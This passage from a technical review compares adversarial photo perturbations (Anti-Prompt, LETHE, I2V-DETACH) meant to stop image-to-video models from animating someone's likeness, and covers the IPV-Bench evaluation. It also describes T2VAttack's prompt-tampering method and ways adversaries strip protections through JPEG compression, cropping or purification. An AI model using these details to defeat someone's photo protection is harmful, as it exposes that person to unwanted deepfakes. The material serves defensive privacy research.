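Long and colleagues treat the prompt as something that repairs damage. The POSTECH team found that ordinary videos also depend on it. When they removed the prompt, subjects moved less realistically, lost their shape and changed from frame to frame. Anti-Prompt therefore perturbs the photo so that the network makes less use of whatever prompt the adversary writes.

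The loss depends on how the model combines text with video. In CogVideoX, a token draws on the video, the photo and the prompt in a single attention operation, and the three compete for weight. In simplified form, the prompt's share is

$$w_{\text{text}} = \frac{e^{s_{\text{text}}}}{e^{s_{\text{video}}} + e^{s_{\text{photo}}} + e^{s_{\text{text}}}}$$

where each $s$ is an attention score. Anti-Prompt lowers $s_{\text{text}}$ and raises the other two. If all three scores start at 1, the prompt gets a third of the weight. Lowering its score to 0 and raising the others to 2 reduces its share to about 6%.

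LTX-Video handles text in a separate cross-attention step and adds the result:

$$z^{\ell+1} = z^{\ell} + z_{\text{self}}^{\ell} + z_{\text{cross}}^{\ell}$$

Here $z^{\ell}$ is the video's features at layer $\ell$, $z_{\text{self}}$ is the information video tokens take from one another, and $z_{\text{cross}}$ is the information they take from the prompt. Anti-Prompt makes $z_{\text{cross}}$ smaller and $z_{\text{self}}$ larger. The two terms are added, so a small change in one doesn't displace the other as it does under softmax. The POSTECH team suggests that this difference explains why the method works better on CogVideoX. That is plausible, though the two models differ in many other ways.

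In both cases, the full loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{enc}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{vis}}$$

The encoder attack $\mathcal{L}_{\text{enc}}$ pulls the photo's latent towards that of a black image, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}$ suppresses the text, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{vis}}$ strengthens the connections that don't involve text. I2VGuard requires generating a reference clip first, but none of these losses does. Protecting a photo took about 7 minutes on CogVideoX and 1.5 minutes on LTX-Video, roughly half the time I2VGuard took.

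### Looking for failures

The POSTECH team thought VBench could miss obvious mistakes. A clip can flow smoothly while a man's arm bends the wrong way, and a lively clip can score badly with nothing wrong in it. The team therefore added a test that uses Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that processes images and text, to check for failures.

Qwen receives a series of timestamped frames and must list up to three concrete observations before giving a score from 1 to 5. It does this separately for four aspects: whether the subject stays the same, whether it keeps its shape, whether the motion is steady and physically possible, and whether the picture is free of defects such as blur or blockiness. A clip with no clear failure gets a 5, and ambiguous evidence gets a 3.

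The scores hardly changed when the team repeated the test five times, and three other models ranked the methods in much the same order. The test is therefore consistent. But models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so agreement with human judgment matters more.

### What Anti-Prompt achieved

The team used 355 photos from VBench and a budget of 8/255, a quarter of Immune2V's. They compared Anti-Prompt with their own version of I2VGuard. The failure score in this table averages the four aspects, and lower scores again mean stronger protection.

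| Measure | CogVideoX, original | CogVideoX, I2VGuard | CogVideoX, Anti-Prompt | LTX-Video, original | LTX-Video, I2VGuard | LTX-Video, Anti-Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | 95.06 | 93.32 | 87.54 | 95.09 | 90.25 | 89.36 |
| Motion smoothness | 98.15 | 97.61 | 95.66 | 99.36 | 98.90 | 98.67 |
| Failure score | 4.58 | 3.92 | 3.25 | 4.13 | 3.28 | 3.12 |
| Failure score, new prompts | 4.38 | 3.86 | 2.99 | 3.13 | 2.46 | 2.38 |

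On CogVideoX, Anti-Prompt lowered subject consistency by 7.5 points, more than four times as much as I2VGuard did. Its advantage was small on LTX-Video, where Anti-Prompt lowered subject consistency by 5.7 points and I2VGuard by 4.8.

The comparison on CogVideoX may overstate Anti-Prompt's advantage over I2VGuard. The encoder attack alone ($\mathcal{L}_{\text{enc}}$) gave a subject consistency of 91.96, lower than the Anti-Prompt paper's full version of I2VGuard, which also includes an encoder attack. Extra losses can interfere with one another, but this at least suggests that the paper's version of I2VGuard wasn't performing at its best. On the failure score, however, that version did better than the encoder attack alone (3.92 against 4.11). Anti-Prompt also changed the photos less than I2VGuard, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 35.1 against 32.9, so its better results didn't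 come from a more visible perturbation.

For the last row of the table, GPT-4 wrote new prompts with more movement. For example, "A man rides a bike down a street" became "A man rides forward, then briefly turns around". These prompts also lowered the scores of clips made from unprotected photos, so the protection's effect is measured by the gap between protected and unprotected clips. On CogVideoX the gap was 1.33 with the original prompts and 1.39 with the new ones. On LTX-Video it shrank from 1.01 to 0.75. Anti-Prompt also worked fairly well when the team computed the perturbation with an empty prompt, giving a subject consistency of 89.56 on CogVideoX. This is good evidence that an owner doesn't need to guess the adversary's prompt.

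In the human study, 30 people from the computer vision community each saw 20 sets of three clips and picked the best and worst in each set. They chose Anti-Prompt's clip as the worst 79.1% of the time, I2VGuard's 10.9% and the unprotected photo's 10.0%. They favored unprotected clips over I2VGuard's only when choosing the best clip (59.5% against 33.5%). The researchers focused on dynamic scenes and human activities, where Anti-Prompt should do best, since they list low-motion scenes as a weakness.

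Viewers would probably notice that something was wrong with a video CogVideoX made from a photo protected with Anti-Prompt, but they might well recognise the person in it. These clips scored 2.49 for freedom from defects and 2.91 for motion, but 4.37 for keeping the subject the same. A 4 means that the subject has drifted slightly but is clearly still the same.

### Transfer and compression

Perturbations transferred much better from CogVideoX to LTX-Video than in the other direction. Those computed on CogVideoX lowered subject consistency on LTX-Video to 89.87, nearly as far as those computed on LTX-Video itself. Those computed on LTX-Video lowered the score on CogVideoX only from 95.06 to 94.34. I2VGuard had the same pattern, with a strong effect from CogVideoX to LTX-Video and none the other way.

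One explanation is that CogVideoX is a good surrogate, and another is that LTX-Video breaks easily whenever the photo is slightly damaged. The compression test points to the second. After JPEG compression at 60% quality, subject consistency on LTX-Video was 85.46 with Anti-Prompt and 85.71 with I2VGuard, both lower than without compression. Compression normally weakens a perturbation, so the compression itself probably harmed the clips. The reported controls include neither random noise nor compressed, unprotected photos, so it is hard to say how much of the effect on LTX-Video comes from either method.

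On CogVideoX, compression removed most of Anti-Prompt's advantage. Its failure score rose from 3.25 to 4.01, while I2VGuard's was 4.03. Cropping the photo to 80% of its width and height and then enlarging it had much the same effect, with scores of 4.05 for Anti-Prompt and 4.06 for I2VGuard. Both settings are fairly harsh, but an adversary needs no skill to apply them.

### Do the two accounts of the prompt agree?

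The accounts fit together in principle. If a good prompt supplies a stable description of the scene at every step, removing it should make ordinary clips less stable, as the POSTECH team found. The same description should help the model recover from a damaged photo, as Long and colleagues argue. Immune2V is designed to imitate the effect of a wrong prompt, and Anti-Prompt is designed to imitate the effect of a missing one.

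Together they also make a prediction. An encoder attack damages the photo, and suppressing the text should take away the model's means of repairing it, so the combination ought to work much better than the encoder attack alone. The POSTECH team tested exactly this on CogVideoX:

| Parts of the loss | Subject consistency | Failure score |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder attack | 91.96 | 4.11 |
| Encoder attack and text suppression | 92.94 | 3.92 |
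| Encoder attack and stronger visual connections | 90.53 | 3.59 |
| All three | 87.54 | 3.25 |

Adding text suppression to the encoder attack made subject consistency slightly better for the adversary and improved the failure score only a little. Strengthening the visual connections did more, but the large effect appeared only with all three parts. This may be because attention weights must add up to one, so weight taken from the text has to go elsewhere, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{vis}}$ sends it to the damaged photo and to video tokens that the photo has already affected.

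Immune2V's results support the same conclusion, since the loss based on a wrong prompt added only 0.4 points to the drop in subject consistency. The prompt seems to help these models recover, but both sets of experiments suggest that it matters less than the explanations based on it imply. Stable Video Diffusion (SVD) produces coherent clips without any text, so any dependence on the prompt must come from how a particular model was designed and trained.

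### Attacks on the prompt itself

Research on text-to-video models, which start from a prompt and no photo, shows more directly how much the wording matters. In *T2VAttack*, Li, Min and colleagues (2025) looked for the small prompt changes that spoiled the video most. The attacker in this case tampers with another user's prompt, for instance through an autocomplete plug-in.

One version of the attack replaces up to three words with synonyms. It finds the most important words by removing each in turn and checking how the video changes. The other version adds one word at the start of the prompt. It generates a clip for each of 64 random words and keeps the word that does the most damage. Neither version needs access to the model's weights.

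They measured damage either by how well the clip matches the original prompt or by how much it moves, using optical flow. These are the scores before and after adding one word, where lower scores mean a stronger attack:

| Model | Match with the prompt | Amount of motion |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 81.1 → 56.0 | 45.2 → 3.4 |
| CogVideoX | 79.8 → 55.1 | 83.6 → 20.7 |
| Open-Sora | 80.1 → 50.0 | 67.9 → 5.5 |
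| HunyuanVideo | 83.0 → 61.6 | 72.1 → 42.2 |

In one example, putting "diffuser" in front of a prompt about a cyclist racing through a city made CogVideoX leave out the cyclist and the bicycle. In another, changing "drinking" to "drink" in the prompt "a panda drinking coffee in a cafe in Paris" removed the panda from the video.

Part of the damage comes from trying many words. On ModelScope, the match with the prompt fell by 11.9 points when Li, Min and colleagues tried 8 words and by 25.1 when they tried 64. Someone who generated 64 clips from the unchanged prompt with different random noise and kept the worst would also get a low score, but the published comparisons don't include this test. Most users would also notice some of the synonyms, as when "A cow running to join a herd of its kind" became "a moo-cow lam to conjoin a herd of its kind".

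They also adapted an attack designed for still-image models, which adds five characters to the prompt to change how the text encoder represents it. On ModelScope, this moved the representation about as far as their own inserted words did, but the video's match with the prompt fell by at most 3.3 points. How far the representation moved had almost no correlation with the damage to the video. An attack on a photo's encoding could likewise change the representation a lot and do little damage to the video.

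The owner of a photo can't use T2VAttack for protection, since the adversary writes the prompt and wants the video to succeed. An I2V model also gets much of its information from the source photo, so a single odd word probably does less harm than it does in text-to-video generation. HunyuanVideo, the most robust of the four models, rewrites prompts before using them, and Li, Min and colleagues say this reduces the effect of the inserted words. If a fitting prompt helps an I2V model recover from a damaged photo, a service that expands "she laughs" into a detailed description of the scene might also weaken a protective perturbation. Neither Long and colleagues nor the POSTECH team tested this.

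## LETHE and I2V-DETACH: how later frames use the source photo

A person's likeness in a generated video has to come from the source photo, and it reaches the later frames mainly through attention. Two methods from October 2026 attack this route. LETHE, by Li, Xing and colleagues, makes the photo's tokens nearly identical and draws the later frames' attention towards them. I2V-DETACH, which Lee and colleagues posted ten days later, turns that attention away from the photo.

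Engineers had relied on this route for years. *Text2Video-Zero* (2023) turns Stable Diffusion into a simple video generator without retraining by making every frame use the first frame's keys and values instead of its own. That was enough to preserve a subject's appearance and identity throughout the clip. Current models learn something similar in training. *CineTrans* (2025) reports that in some layers of Wan 2.1, all the video tokens attend strongly to the first time slice. *RainFusion2.0* (2025) speeds up generation by skipping part of the attention computation, but it always keeps the connections to the first frame because the video gets noticeably worse without them.

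### A limit on what later frames can receive

A later token receives from the photo a weighted average of the photo tokens' values. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the average lies in the values' *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. For two values, this is the line segment between them, and for three, it is the triangle they form.

Li, Xing and colleagues use this to limit how much the later tokens can differ in what they receive. Suppose the smallest ball that contains all the photo's values $v_i$ has centre $c$ and radius $R$. If $M$ later tokens receive $r_1, \dots, r_M$ from the photo, and $\bar r$ is the mean of these, then

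$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\|r_m-\bar r\|^2 \le R^2$$

The proof is short. Every value is within $R$ of the centre, so any weighted average of the values is too:

$$\|r_m - c\| = \Big\|\sum_i w_{mi}(v_i - c)\Big\| \le \sum_i w_{mi}\|v_i - c\| \le R$$

The average squared distance from $c$ is therefore at most $R^2$. The mean of a set of points minimizes the average squared distance to them, so measuring from $\bar r$ instead of $c$ cannot increase it.

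For example, a photo might have two tokens, a face with value (4, 0) and a wall with value (0, 0). The smallest circle around them has centre (2, 0) and radius 2, so the bound is 4. The later tokens reach this bound only if half of them attend entirely to the face and half entirely to the wall. With softer weights of 0.88 and 0.12, a later cheek token receives (3.52, 0) and a later wall token receives (0.48, 0), and the average squared distance from their mean is 2.31.

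If the spread of the values shrinks by 30%, they become (3.4, 0) and (0.6, 0). The radius falls to 1.4, and the bound falls by about half, to 1.96. With the same weights, the actual variety also falls by about half, from 2.31 to 1.13.

### Shrinking the values inside a model

Li, Xing and colleagues tested whether this spread matters by pulling the photo's values towards their mean inside the model, then letting generation continue. A 20% contraction caused visible artifacts, and a 30% contraction destroyed the clip.

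The bound alone doesn't predict such a sharp effect. It limits how much variety later tokens can receive, but doesn't specify how much they need. It also covers only one attention operation, while a video passes through dozens of layers at each of dozens of denoising steps. Later layers could have restored the lost contrast, since these networks routinely rescale their features. Each token also keeps its own features and adds what it receives to them. Only the experiment shows that the damage persists.

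Another possible explanation is that any change of that size would have broken the network, which was never trained on contracted values. Moving each value the same distance in a random direction would test this, since the values would stay at least as spread out as before. If the clip survived, that would show that the loss of spread caused the damage, not the size of the change.

### How LETHE works

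LETHE looks for a perturbation of the photo that has a similar effect from outside. It has two losses, which for one layer come to roughly

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vc}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\|v_i-\bar v\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{aa}} = -\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m,i}\frac{q_m\cdot k_i}{\sqrt d}$$

where $N$ is the number of photo tokens and $\bar v$ the mean of their values. The first, *value collapse*, pulls the values together. The second, *attention attraction*, makes the photo's keys match the later tokens' queries better, so that later frames draw more on the photo and less on tokens that might make up for the damage. Most of these models normalise their keys, so the attack can't succeed just by making the keys longer. LETHE minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{vc}} + \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{aa}}$ in 100 steps, using a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) with momentum.

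A low value of the first loss doesn't guarantee a low bound. The loss measures the average squared distance from the mean, while the bound depends on the radius of the ball, which the most extreme values determine. Suppose 3,599 of Wan's 3,600 photo tokens had identical values and the last one lay 10 units away. The loss would be about 0.03, but the radius would be 5 and the bound 25, because a later token could attend only to the outlier. This extreme case is unlikely because squaring the distances penalises outliers heavily.

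### Results on Wan 2.1

Li, Xing and colleagues took 350 frames with clearly visible faces from each of two video collections, CelebV-Text for portraits and Kinetics-700 for people in action. This table gives their results for Wan 2.1 on the portraits, with a budget of 16/255. They measured identity similarity (ISM) with two face-recognition networks, ArcFace and FaceNet, and video quality with Q-Align. Lower scores mean stronger protection.

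| Photo | ISM (ArcFace) | ISM (FaceNet) | Video quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.817 | 0.873 | 0.946 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.734 | 0.822 | 0.697 |
| SDS+ | 0.676 | 0.802 | 0.647 |
| AdvDM | 0.608 | 0.747 | 0.687 |
| I2VGuard | 0.582 | 0.726 | 0.705 |
| Anti-Prompt | 0.524 | 0.712 | 0.899 |
| LETHE | 0.428 | 0.531 | 0.498 |

LETHE has the lowest score in every column, and it also scored lowest on the action photos and on CogVideoX. Its lead in likeness was smaller on CogVideoX portraits, where ISM with ArcFace was 0.297 for LETHE, 0.342 for Anti-Prompt and 0.661 without protection. At half the budget, LETHE's ISM on Wan 2.1 was 0.58, about the same as I2VGuard's at the full budget.

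Li, Xing and colleagues left Anti-I2V and Immune2V out of their comparison, although they knew of both. They also tested Anti-Prompt on Wan 2.1, but Anti-Prompt's developers had reported protection results only for CogVideoX and LTX-Video. Li, Sheng and colleagues found no measurable effect for most of the protections in their benchmark, but they did not test LETHE or I2V-DETACH.

### Likeness as the measure of success

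Video quality alone is a poor measure of protection, as the scores for PhotoGuard and Anti-Prompt show. PhotoGuard made the clips look much worse, but they still showed the person. Anti-Prompt made the face much less like the original while hardly affecting the clips' quality. Anti-Prompt's result is usually better for the photo's owner, because a video can humiliate them even if it looks bad, but mostly can't if it shows someone else.

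But likeness has limits as a measure. A frozen clip of the kind *Vid-Freeze* aims for counts as a failure, even though it shows the person doing nothing new. The two face-recognition networks also give different estimates of the effect. Anti-Prompt lowered ISM by 36% when measured with ArcFace but by only 18% with FaceNet. For LETHE the figures were 48% and 39%, so its measured effect depends less on the choice of network.

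Averaging over frames can also hide footage in which the person is easy to recognise. Imagine an 81-frame clip in which the first 20 frames have an ISM of 0.8 and the other 61 have 0.3. The average is 0.42, close to LETHE's score, yet the person is easy to recognise for more than a second, and an adversary could cut off the rest. This pattern is quite likely because the first frame of an image-to-video (I2V) clip is nearly identical to the photo. The number of seconds for which a face-recognition system still identifies the person would be more useful to the owner than an average.

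I2V-DETACH also treats losing the source photo as more important than reducing image quality, but it measures that loss differently. Its main score is DINO similarity, which can stay high if a different person appears in the same kitchen and fall if the original person turns around. The paper reports no face-recognition scores, though most of its photos were related to people.

### What LETHE's other tests show

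With value collapse alone, ISM on Wan 2.1 portraits was 0.590, no better than I2VGuard's. Adding attention attraction lowered it to 0.428, so attention attraction accounts for about 42% of the total drop. On the action photos, its share was about 28%. These figures are averages over three runs, which makes them more reliable than most in this field. But Li, Xing and colleagues didn't test attention attraction by itself, so it isn't clear whether it works only by directing later frames to collapsed values or also does damage by taking attention away from everything else.

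Perturbations computed on Wan 2.1 transferred fairly well to other models. On LightX2V and AccVideo, which share its architecture, all the scores fell by around 40%. On Stable Video Diffusion (SVD) and LTX-Video, ISM fell by around 30%, more than with Anti-Prompt. The paper's tentative explanation is that all these models gather information from the photo through softmax attention, so making the photo tokens less varied should harm them all.

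That explanation fits SVD poorly. SVD gives every frame its own copy of the photo, so a later frame depends much less on the first one for the face. A 30% drop on SVD suggests that the perturbation also causes some simpler damage, perhaps to the photo's encoding. This helps the photo's owner, but it weakens the case that value collapse explains the transfer.

LETHE held up fairly well in tests with JPEG compression at 70% quality, blur, noise, a reduction in the number of colours, and four purification methods. Two of the purification methods, IMPRESS and GrIDPure, raised ISM from 0.43 to about 0.56, compared with about 0.80 for clean photos. An adversary who used either one would recover roughly a third of the lost likeness. Different prompts and random seeds changed the scores by no more than about 0.03.

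### How I2V-DETACH works

I2V-DETACH also has two losses, and Lee and colleagues add them with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{svd}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ivc}}$$

The first, *source-video decoupling* (SVD, unrelated to Stable Video Diffusion), weakens the match between the later frames' queries and the photo's keys. The second, *intra-video coupling*, strengthens the match between the later frames' queries and keys, so that they draw more on one another.

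I2V-DETACH shares three of its four authors with *Anti-Prompt*, an attack that raises attention to the photo while weakening the prompt. I2V-DETACH, which followed within months, lowers attention to the photo instead.

Measuring attention between a photo and a video requires a video. I2VGuard and Anti-I2V generate one first, which takes time. I2V-DETACH uses a crude substitute instead. It adds faint noise to the photo, encodes the result and repeats that latent in every later time slice. At each PGD step it adjusts the noise slightly, so the substitute gradually drifts away from the photo. On CogVideoX, DINO similarity was 65.5 with the drifting substitute, 67.4 with properly generated clips, 70.8 with plain copies of the photo and 72.6 with black frames.

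Like Immune2V, the attack uses only early denoising steps, here the first 10%. It also uses only the middle half of the network's layers and needs no prompt. Protecting one photo takes about 10 minutes and 62 GB of graphics memory.

### What I2V-DETACH achieved

Lee and colleagues used a budget of 8/255, half of LETHE's. On CogVideoX, I2V-DETACH lowered DINO similarity from 89.2 for unprotected photos to 65.5, while AdvPaint, the best of the earlier methods, lowered it only to 78.4. Even at 4/255, I2V-DETACH lowered it to 77.7. A version that also perturbs the photo's frequencies, as Anti-I2V does, scored 63.3 on CogVideoX, 58.9 on LTX-Video and 51.4 on Open-Sora 1.2.

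The clips failed differently depending on the model. CogVideoX often produced a clean video that followed the prompt but no longer resembled the photo. Its VBench imaging quality was 67.6 with the frequency version, compared with 70.0 for unprotected photos. On LTX-Video the picture collapsed, and imaging quality fell from 67.6 to 58.5. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the kind of attention they attack, which in LTX-Video organises the picture across both space and time. In Open-Sora they attack only the layers that connect frames.

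The human study is the best evidence for the method. The 20 participants rated the clips' faithfulness to the photo from 1 to 5 and chose the method that protected the photo best. The instructions didn't tell them to prefer clips that looked different from the photo.

| | CogVideoX | LTX-Video | Open-Sora 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, best earlier method | 3.33 | 2.46 | 2.94 |
| Faithfulness, I2V-DETACH | 1.46 | 1.49 | 1.64 |
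| Chose I2V-DETACH as best protection | 82% | 53% | 65% |

These differences are large, given that guessing among the five methods would give each 20%. But the study used only ten clips per model and method, and it didn't test whether the person was recognisable.

When Lee and colleagues used one loss at a time, the decoupling loss, which gives the method its name, lowered DINO similarity only to 78.2, while intra-video coupling lowered it to 72.4. But in example clips, they found that coupling alone made the video livelier without detaching it from the photo. The score may have fallen because the subject moved more, which is a good reason not to treat DINO similarity as a measure of likeness.

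Purification removed part of the effect. On photos protected with the basic version, GrIDPure raised DINO similarity from 65.5 to 74.8, and JPEG compression raised it to 74.3. The frequency version was much more robust, with similarity rising from 63.3 to 64.8 after GrIDPure.

### Transfer and a single perturbation for every photo

I2V-DETACH lost most of its advantage when the adversary used a different model from the one on which the perturbation was computed. Lee and colleagues ran eight such tests, and I2V-DETACH had the lowest DINO similarity in all of them, but it led the next best method by only 0.9 to 2.5 points. When they computed and tested the perturbation on CogVideoX, I2V-DETACH led by 12.9 points.

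On the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, DINO similarity fell from 92.4 to 83.3. On Luma Ray 3.2, the commercial model in these tests, it fell from 83.6 to 78.6, and I2VGuard lowered it almost as far, to 79.5. Both tests used only 30 photos. The nine-point drop on Wan 2.1 is respectable, but clips that score 83 still look a lot like the photo.

*Rebalancing Reference Frame Dominance to Improve Motion in Image-to-Video Models* (2026) treats excessive attention to the source photo as a reason why I2V clips move too little. If that is right, a perturbation that only slightly reduces this attention might help the adversary by producing a livelier video of the same person. Some of I2V-DETACH's failures are consistent with this possibility, since only the background or the overall tone changed.

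Lee and colleagues also computed a single perturbation that anyone could add to any photo without the ten minutes of computation. They trained it on 250 photos and tested it on others. It lowered DINO similarity on CogVideoX from 89.2 to 83.5, about a quarter of the drop achieved by perturbations computed for each photo. They write that this universal perturbation outperformed the photo-specific versions of EditShield and I2VGuard. It beat I2VGuard on two of their three measures, but I2VGuard lowered DINO similarity slightly more, to 83.0.

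### How can opposite attacks both work?

In a real model, a later token divides its attention between the photo and everything else. What it receives is

$$y_m = a_m r_m + (1-a_m)\,o_m$$

where $a_m$ is the share of attention that goes to the photo, $r_m$ the average of the photo's values and $o_m$ the average of all the other values. The photo can make one token's features differ from another's only to the extent that $a$ and the spread of $r$ allow. As a rough guide, one can multiply the share by the radius $R$.

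If the share is 0.1 and the radius is 2, their product is 0.2. An attack like I2V-DETACH might cut the share to 0.02 and leave the radius at 2, which reduces the product to 0.04. An attack like LETHE might cut the radius to 0.2 and double the share to 0.2, which also gives 0.04. Either way, the later frames lose 80% of what distinguishes the face from the wall.

The rest of what the later frames receive differs between the two attacks. Under I2V-DETACH, 98% of it comes from the other frames and the prompt, which may be undamaged, so the model can produce a good video of somebody else. Under LETHE, a fifth of it is nearly the same vector for every token, which should degrade the picture. The results on CogVideoX fit this. LETHE smeared the subject into unrecognisable textures and cut video quality from 0.91 to 0.49, while I2V-DETACH left imaging quality almost intact. However, the two teams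 used different photos, budgets and quality scores, and neither tested the other's method.

In this simple account, attracting attention is risky unless the values have collapsed enough to offset it. If LETHE doubled the share but shrank the radius by only 30%, their product would rise from 0.2 to 0.28, and the later frames would receive more of the face than before. LETHE's results suggest this doesn't happen on Wan 2.1, but it could happen on a model where the collapse transfers poorly and the attraction transfers well.

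Lee and colleagues measured what share of the video tokens' attention goes to the photo, using a clip generated from the clean photo. The table shows this share alongside DINO similarity.

| Method | CogVideoX, share | CogVideoX, DINO | Open-Sora, share | Open-Sora, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.087 | 89.2 | 0.237 | 87.3 |
| EditShield | 0.085 | 86.1 | 0.220 | 70.1 |
| AdvPaint | 0.090 | 78.4 | 0.282 | 58.8 |
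| I2VGuard | 0.080 | 83.0 | 0.246 | 77.7 |
| Anti-I2V | 0.063 | 82.3 | 0.233 | 77.3 |
| I2V-DETACH | 0.015 | 65.5 | 0.178 | 56.5 (at 6/255) |

I2V-DETACH cut the share on CogVideoX by 83%, as its developers intended. But changes in the share don't reliably predict the damage. On Open-Sora, AdvPaint raised the share by 19% and I2V-DETACH lowered it by 25%, but their DINO scores were almost the same. On CogVideoX, AdvPaint did more damage than Anti-I2V, even though AdvPaint raised the share slightly and Anti-I2V cut it by 28%.

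Reducing attention by about 28% therefore left CogVideoX's clips fairly close to the photo, while contracting the values by 30% destroyed the clip in LETHE's experiment. By the rough guide above, the two changes should have had similar effects. The spread of the values may matter more than the amount of attention, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

Other research gives a further reason not to equate attention with influence. *Analysis of Attention in Video Diffusion Transformers* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied Mochi, another open video model. In some of its attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, most tokens attend to one token whose value vector is very small. Switching off all of these heads did not reduce video quality, but switching off the same number of other heads did. LETHE tries to create a similar pattern in heads that normally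 carry the person's appearance.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A researcher could generate one clip from the clean photo and another from the protected photo, with the same prompt and random noise, and copy parts of the first run into the second. The photo tokens' keys largely determine how much attention they attract, and their values determine what they pass on, so the two explanations make different predictions:

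| Copied from the clean run | Photo protected with LETHE | Photo protected with I2V-DETACH |
|---|---|---|
| Values only | The likeness returns | The likeness stays lost |
| Keys only | The likeness stays mostly lost | The likeness returns |
| Both | The likeness returns | The likeness returns |

If the likeness was still lost with both copied, the attack must have worked through another path. On Wan 2.1, that could be the CLIP features or the traces of the photo that the encoder carries into later time slices.

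Such an experiment is feasible. Wen and colleagues copied entire attention maps from one run of a small version of Wan 2.1 into another. The second run's prompt described a running dog, but its video resembled the first run's video of a car. A full map for a five-second clip of 75,600 tokens has 5.7 billion entries. Copying only the photo's keys and values would take less data, because they cover only 3,600 tokens.

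Two simpler tests on an unprotected photo would show the most each attack could achieve. The test for I2V-DETACH would block all attention from later frames to the photo. *Map the Flow* (2025) applies this technique, called attention knockout, to models that answer questions about videos. The test for LETHE would replace every photo value with the mean of all the photo values. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) uses a related method, replacing an attention head's output with its average over the whole video. If the first test produced a clean video of a stranger and the second produced a smear, that would explain why the two methods fail so differently on CogVideoX.

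The answer also matters for defence, because an adversary with an open model can change its attention. Adding about 1.8 to every photo token's score before the softmax would raise the photo's share of attention on CogVideoX from 0.015 back to about 0.087. If I2V-DETACH works as its developers believe, this might restore much of the likeness, although the attention might not return to the right parts of the photo. Against LETHE, the same change should make the video worse.

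## IPV-Bench: five protections compared on four video models

Most published tests of protective perturbations come from teams proposing their own methods. IPV-Bench is the main exception for image-to-video (I2V) generation. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) first posted it in March 2026 as *IP-Bench* and later revised it. They tested five existing protections under the same conditions, and their results are much less encouraging than those in the papers that introduced the methods.

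### Pictures, prompts and models

The current version uses 500 pictures, 100 in each of five domains: faces, artworks, natural scenes, objects and animals. Three of the protections (PhotoGuard, Mist and EditShield) come from work on still images, and the other two (VGMShield and I2VGuard) target video generators. The tests used more than 22,000 videos.

Vision-language models wrote and checked one prompt for each picture. The prompts average 36 words and emphasise motion, as an adversary's prompts might. One describes a young woman turning her head while her hair sways in the breeze and the city behind her blurs. Long and colleagues think a prompt that fits the picture helps a model recover from a damaged photo. If they are right, these detailed prompts make the test harder for the protections than short ones would.

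| Model | Frames | Length of clip | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 (5 billion parameters) | 41 | 2.6 s | Open |
| SkyReels-V2 (1.3 billion parameters) | 49 | 6.1 s | Open |
| Stable Video Diffusion (SVD) | 25 | 3.1 s | Open |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 97 | 4.0 s | Commercial service |

The benchmark's first version gave the protections different budgets, including 4/255 for EditShield and 17/255 for Mist. EditShield damaged the videos less than random noise did, but this meant little because the noise had a budget of 16/255. All five protections now have that budget. Li, Sheng and colleagues write that the remaining differences reflect how a method allocates its perturbation, not how large the perturbation is. This is only partly true, because the budget limits only the largest change to any colour value, and Mist's typical change is still about two and a half times I2VGuard's.

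### Fréchet Video Distance

The benchmark's main measure of success is the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (2018) introduced as a way to evaluate video generators. A network trained to recognise actions converts each clip into a list of numbers, usually 400 of them. For each set of clips, one then computes the average list, $\mu$, and the covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) gives the distance between two sets as

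$$\mathrm{FVD} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\left(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\,\Sigma_2\,\Sigma_1^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. If the network gave only one number per clip, this would reduce to $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. For example, if the clips from clean photos averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and those from protected photos averaged 11 with a standard deviation of 3, the distance would be 1 + 1 = 2.

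FVD takes no account of which clip came from which photo. If every protected portrait in a collection produced a flawless video of the next person in it, each owner would be very well protected. But the set of videos from the protected portraits would be nearly the same as the set from the originals, so the FVD would be close to zero. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* attributes some apparently contradictory findings to people reading this number as a measure of each sample's quality.

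FVD also depends more on how frames look than on how they move. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (2024) reports that severely corrupting the motion raises FVD only slightly. It attributes this to FVD's network, which learned from videos whose action can often be recognized from their content. An attack that makes a person twitch or freeze but leaves each frame looking good could therefore get a low FVD.

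### The noise floor

Two sets of clips from the same model and the same kind of photo will still differ by chance. Suppose each clip gives 400 independent numbers with a variance of 1. For two independent sets of $N$ clips, the first term of the formula then averages

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 = \frac{2 \times 400}{N}$$

For the same model, this comes to 1.6 with 500 clips, 5.3 with 150 and 8 with 100. Errors in estimating the covariance add more. *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* shows the same effect with real clips and recommends comparing FVD scores only between sets of equal size. *Beyond FVD* (2024) uses 5,000 clips as its reference for judging when the score has settled, ten times as many as IPV-Bench has for each combination of protection and model.

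Li, Sheng and colleagues measured the FVD between two resamples of videos from unprotected photos to see how large a score chance can produce. They call this distance the noise floor. A protection counts as having an effect only if the FVD between its videos and the unprotected ones is above the floor. If the floor for some model were 7, a protection that scored 6 would have no measurable effect.

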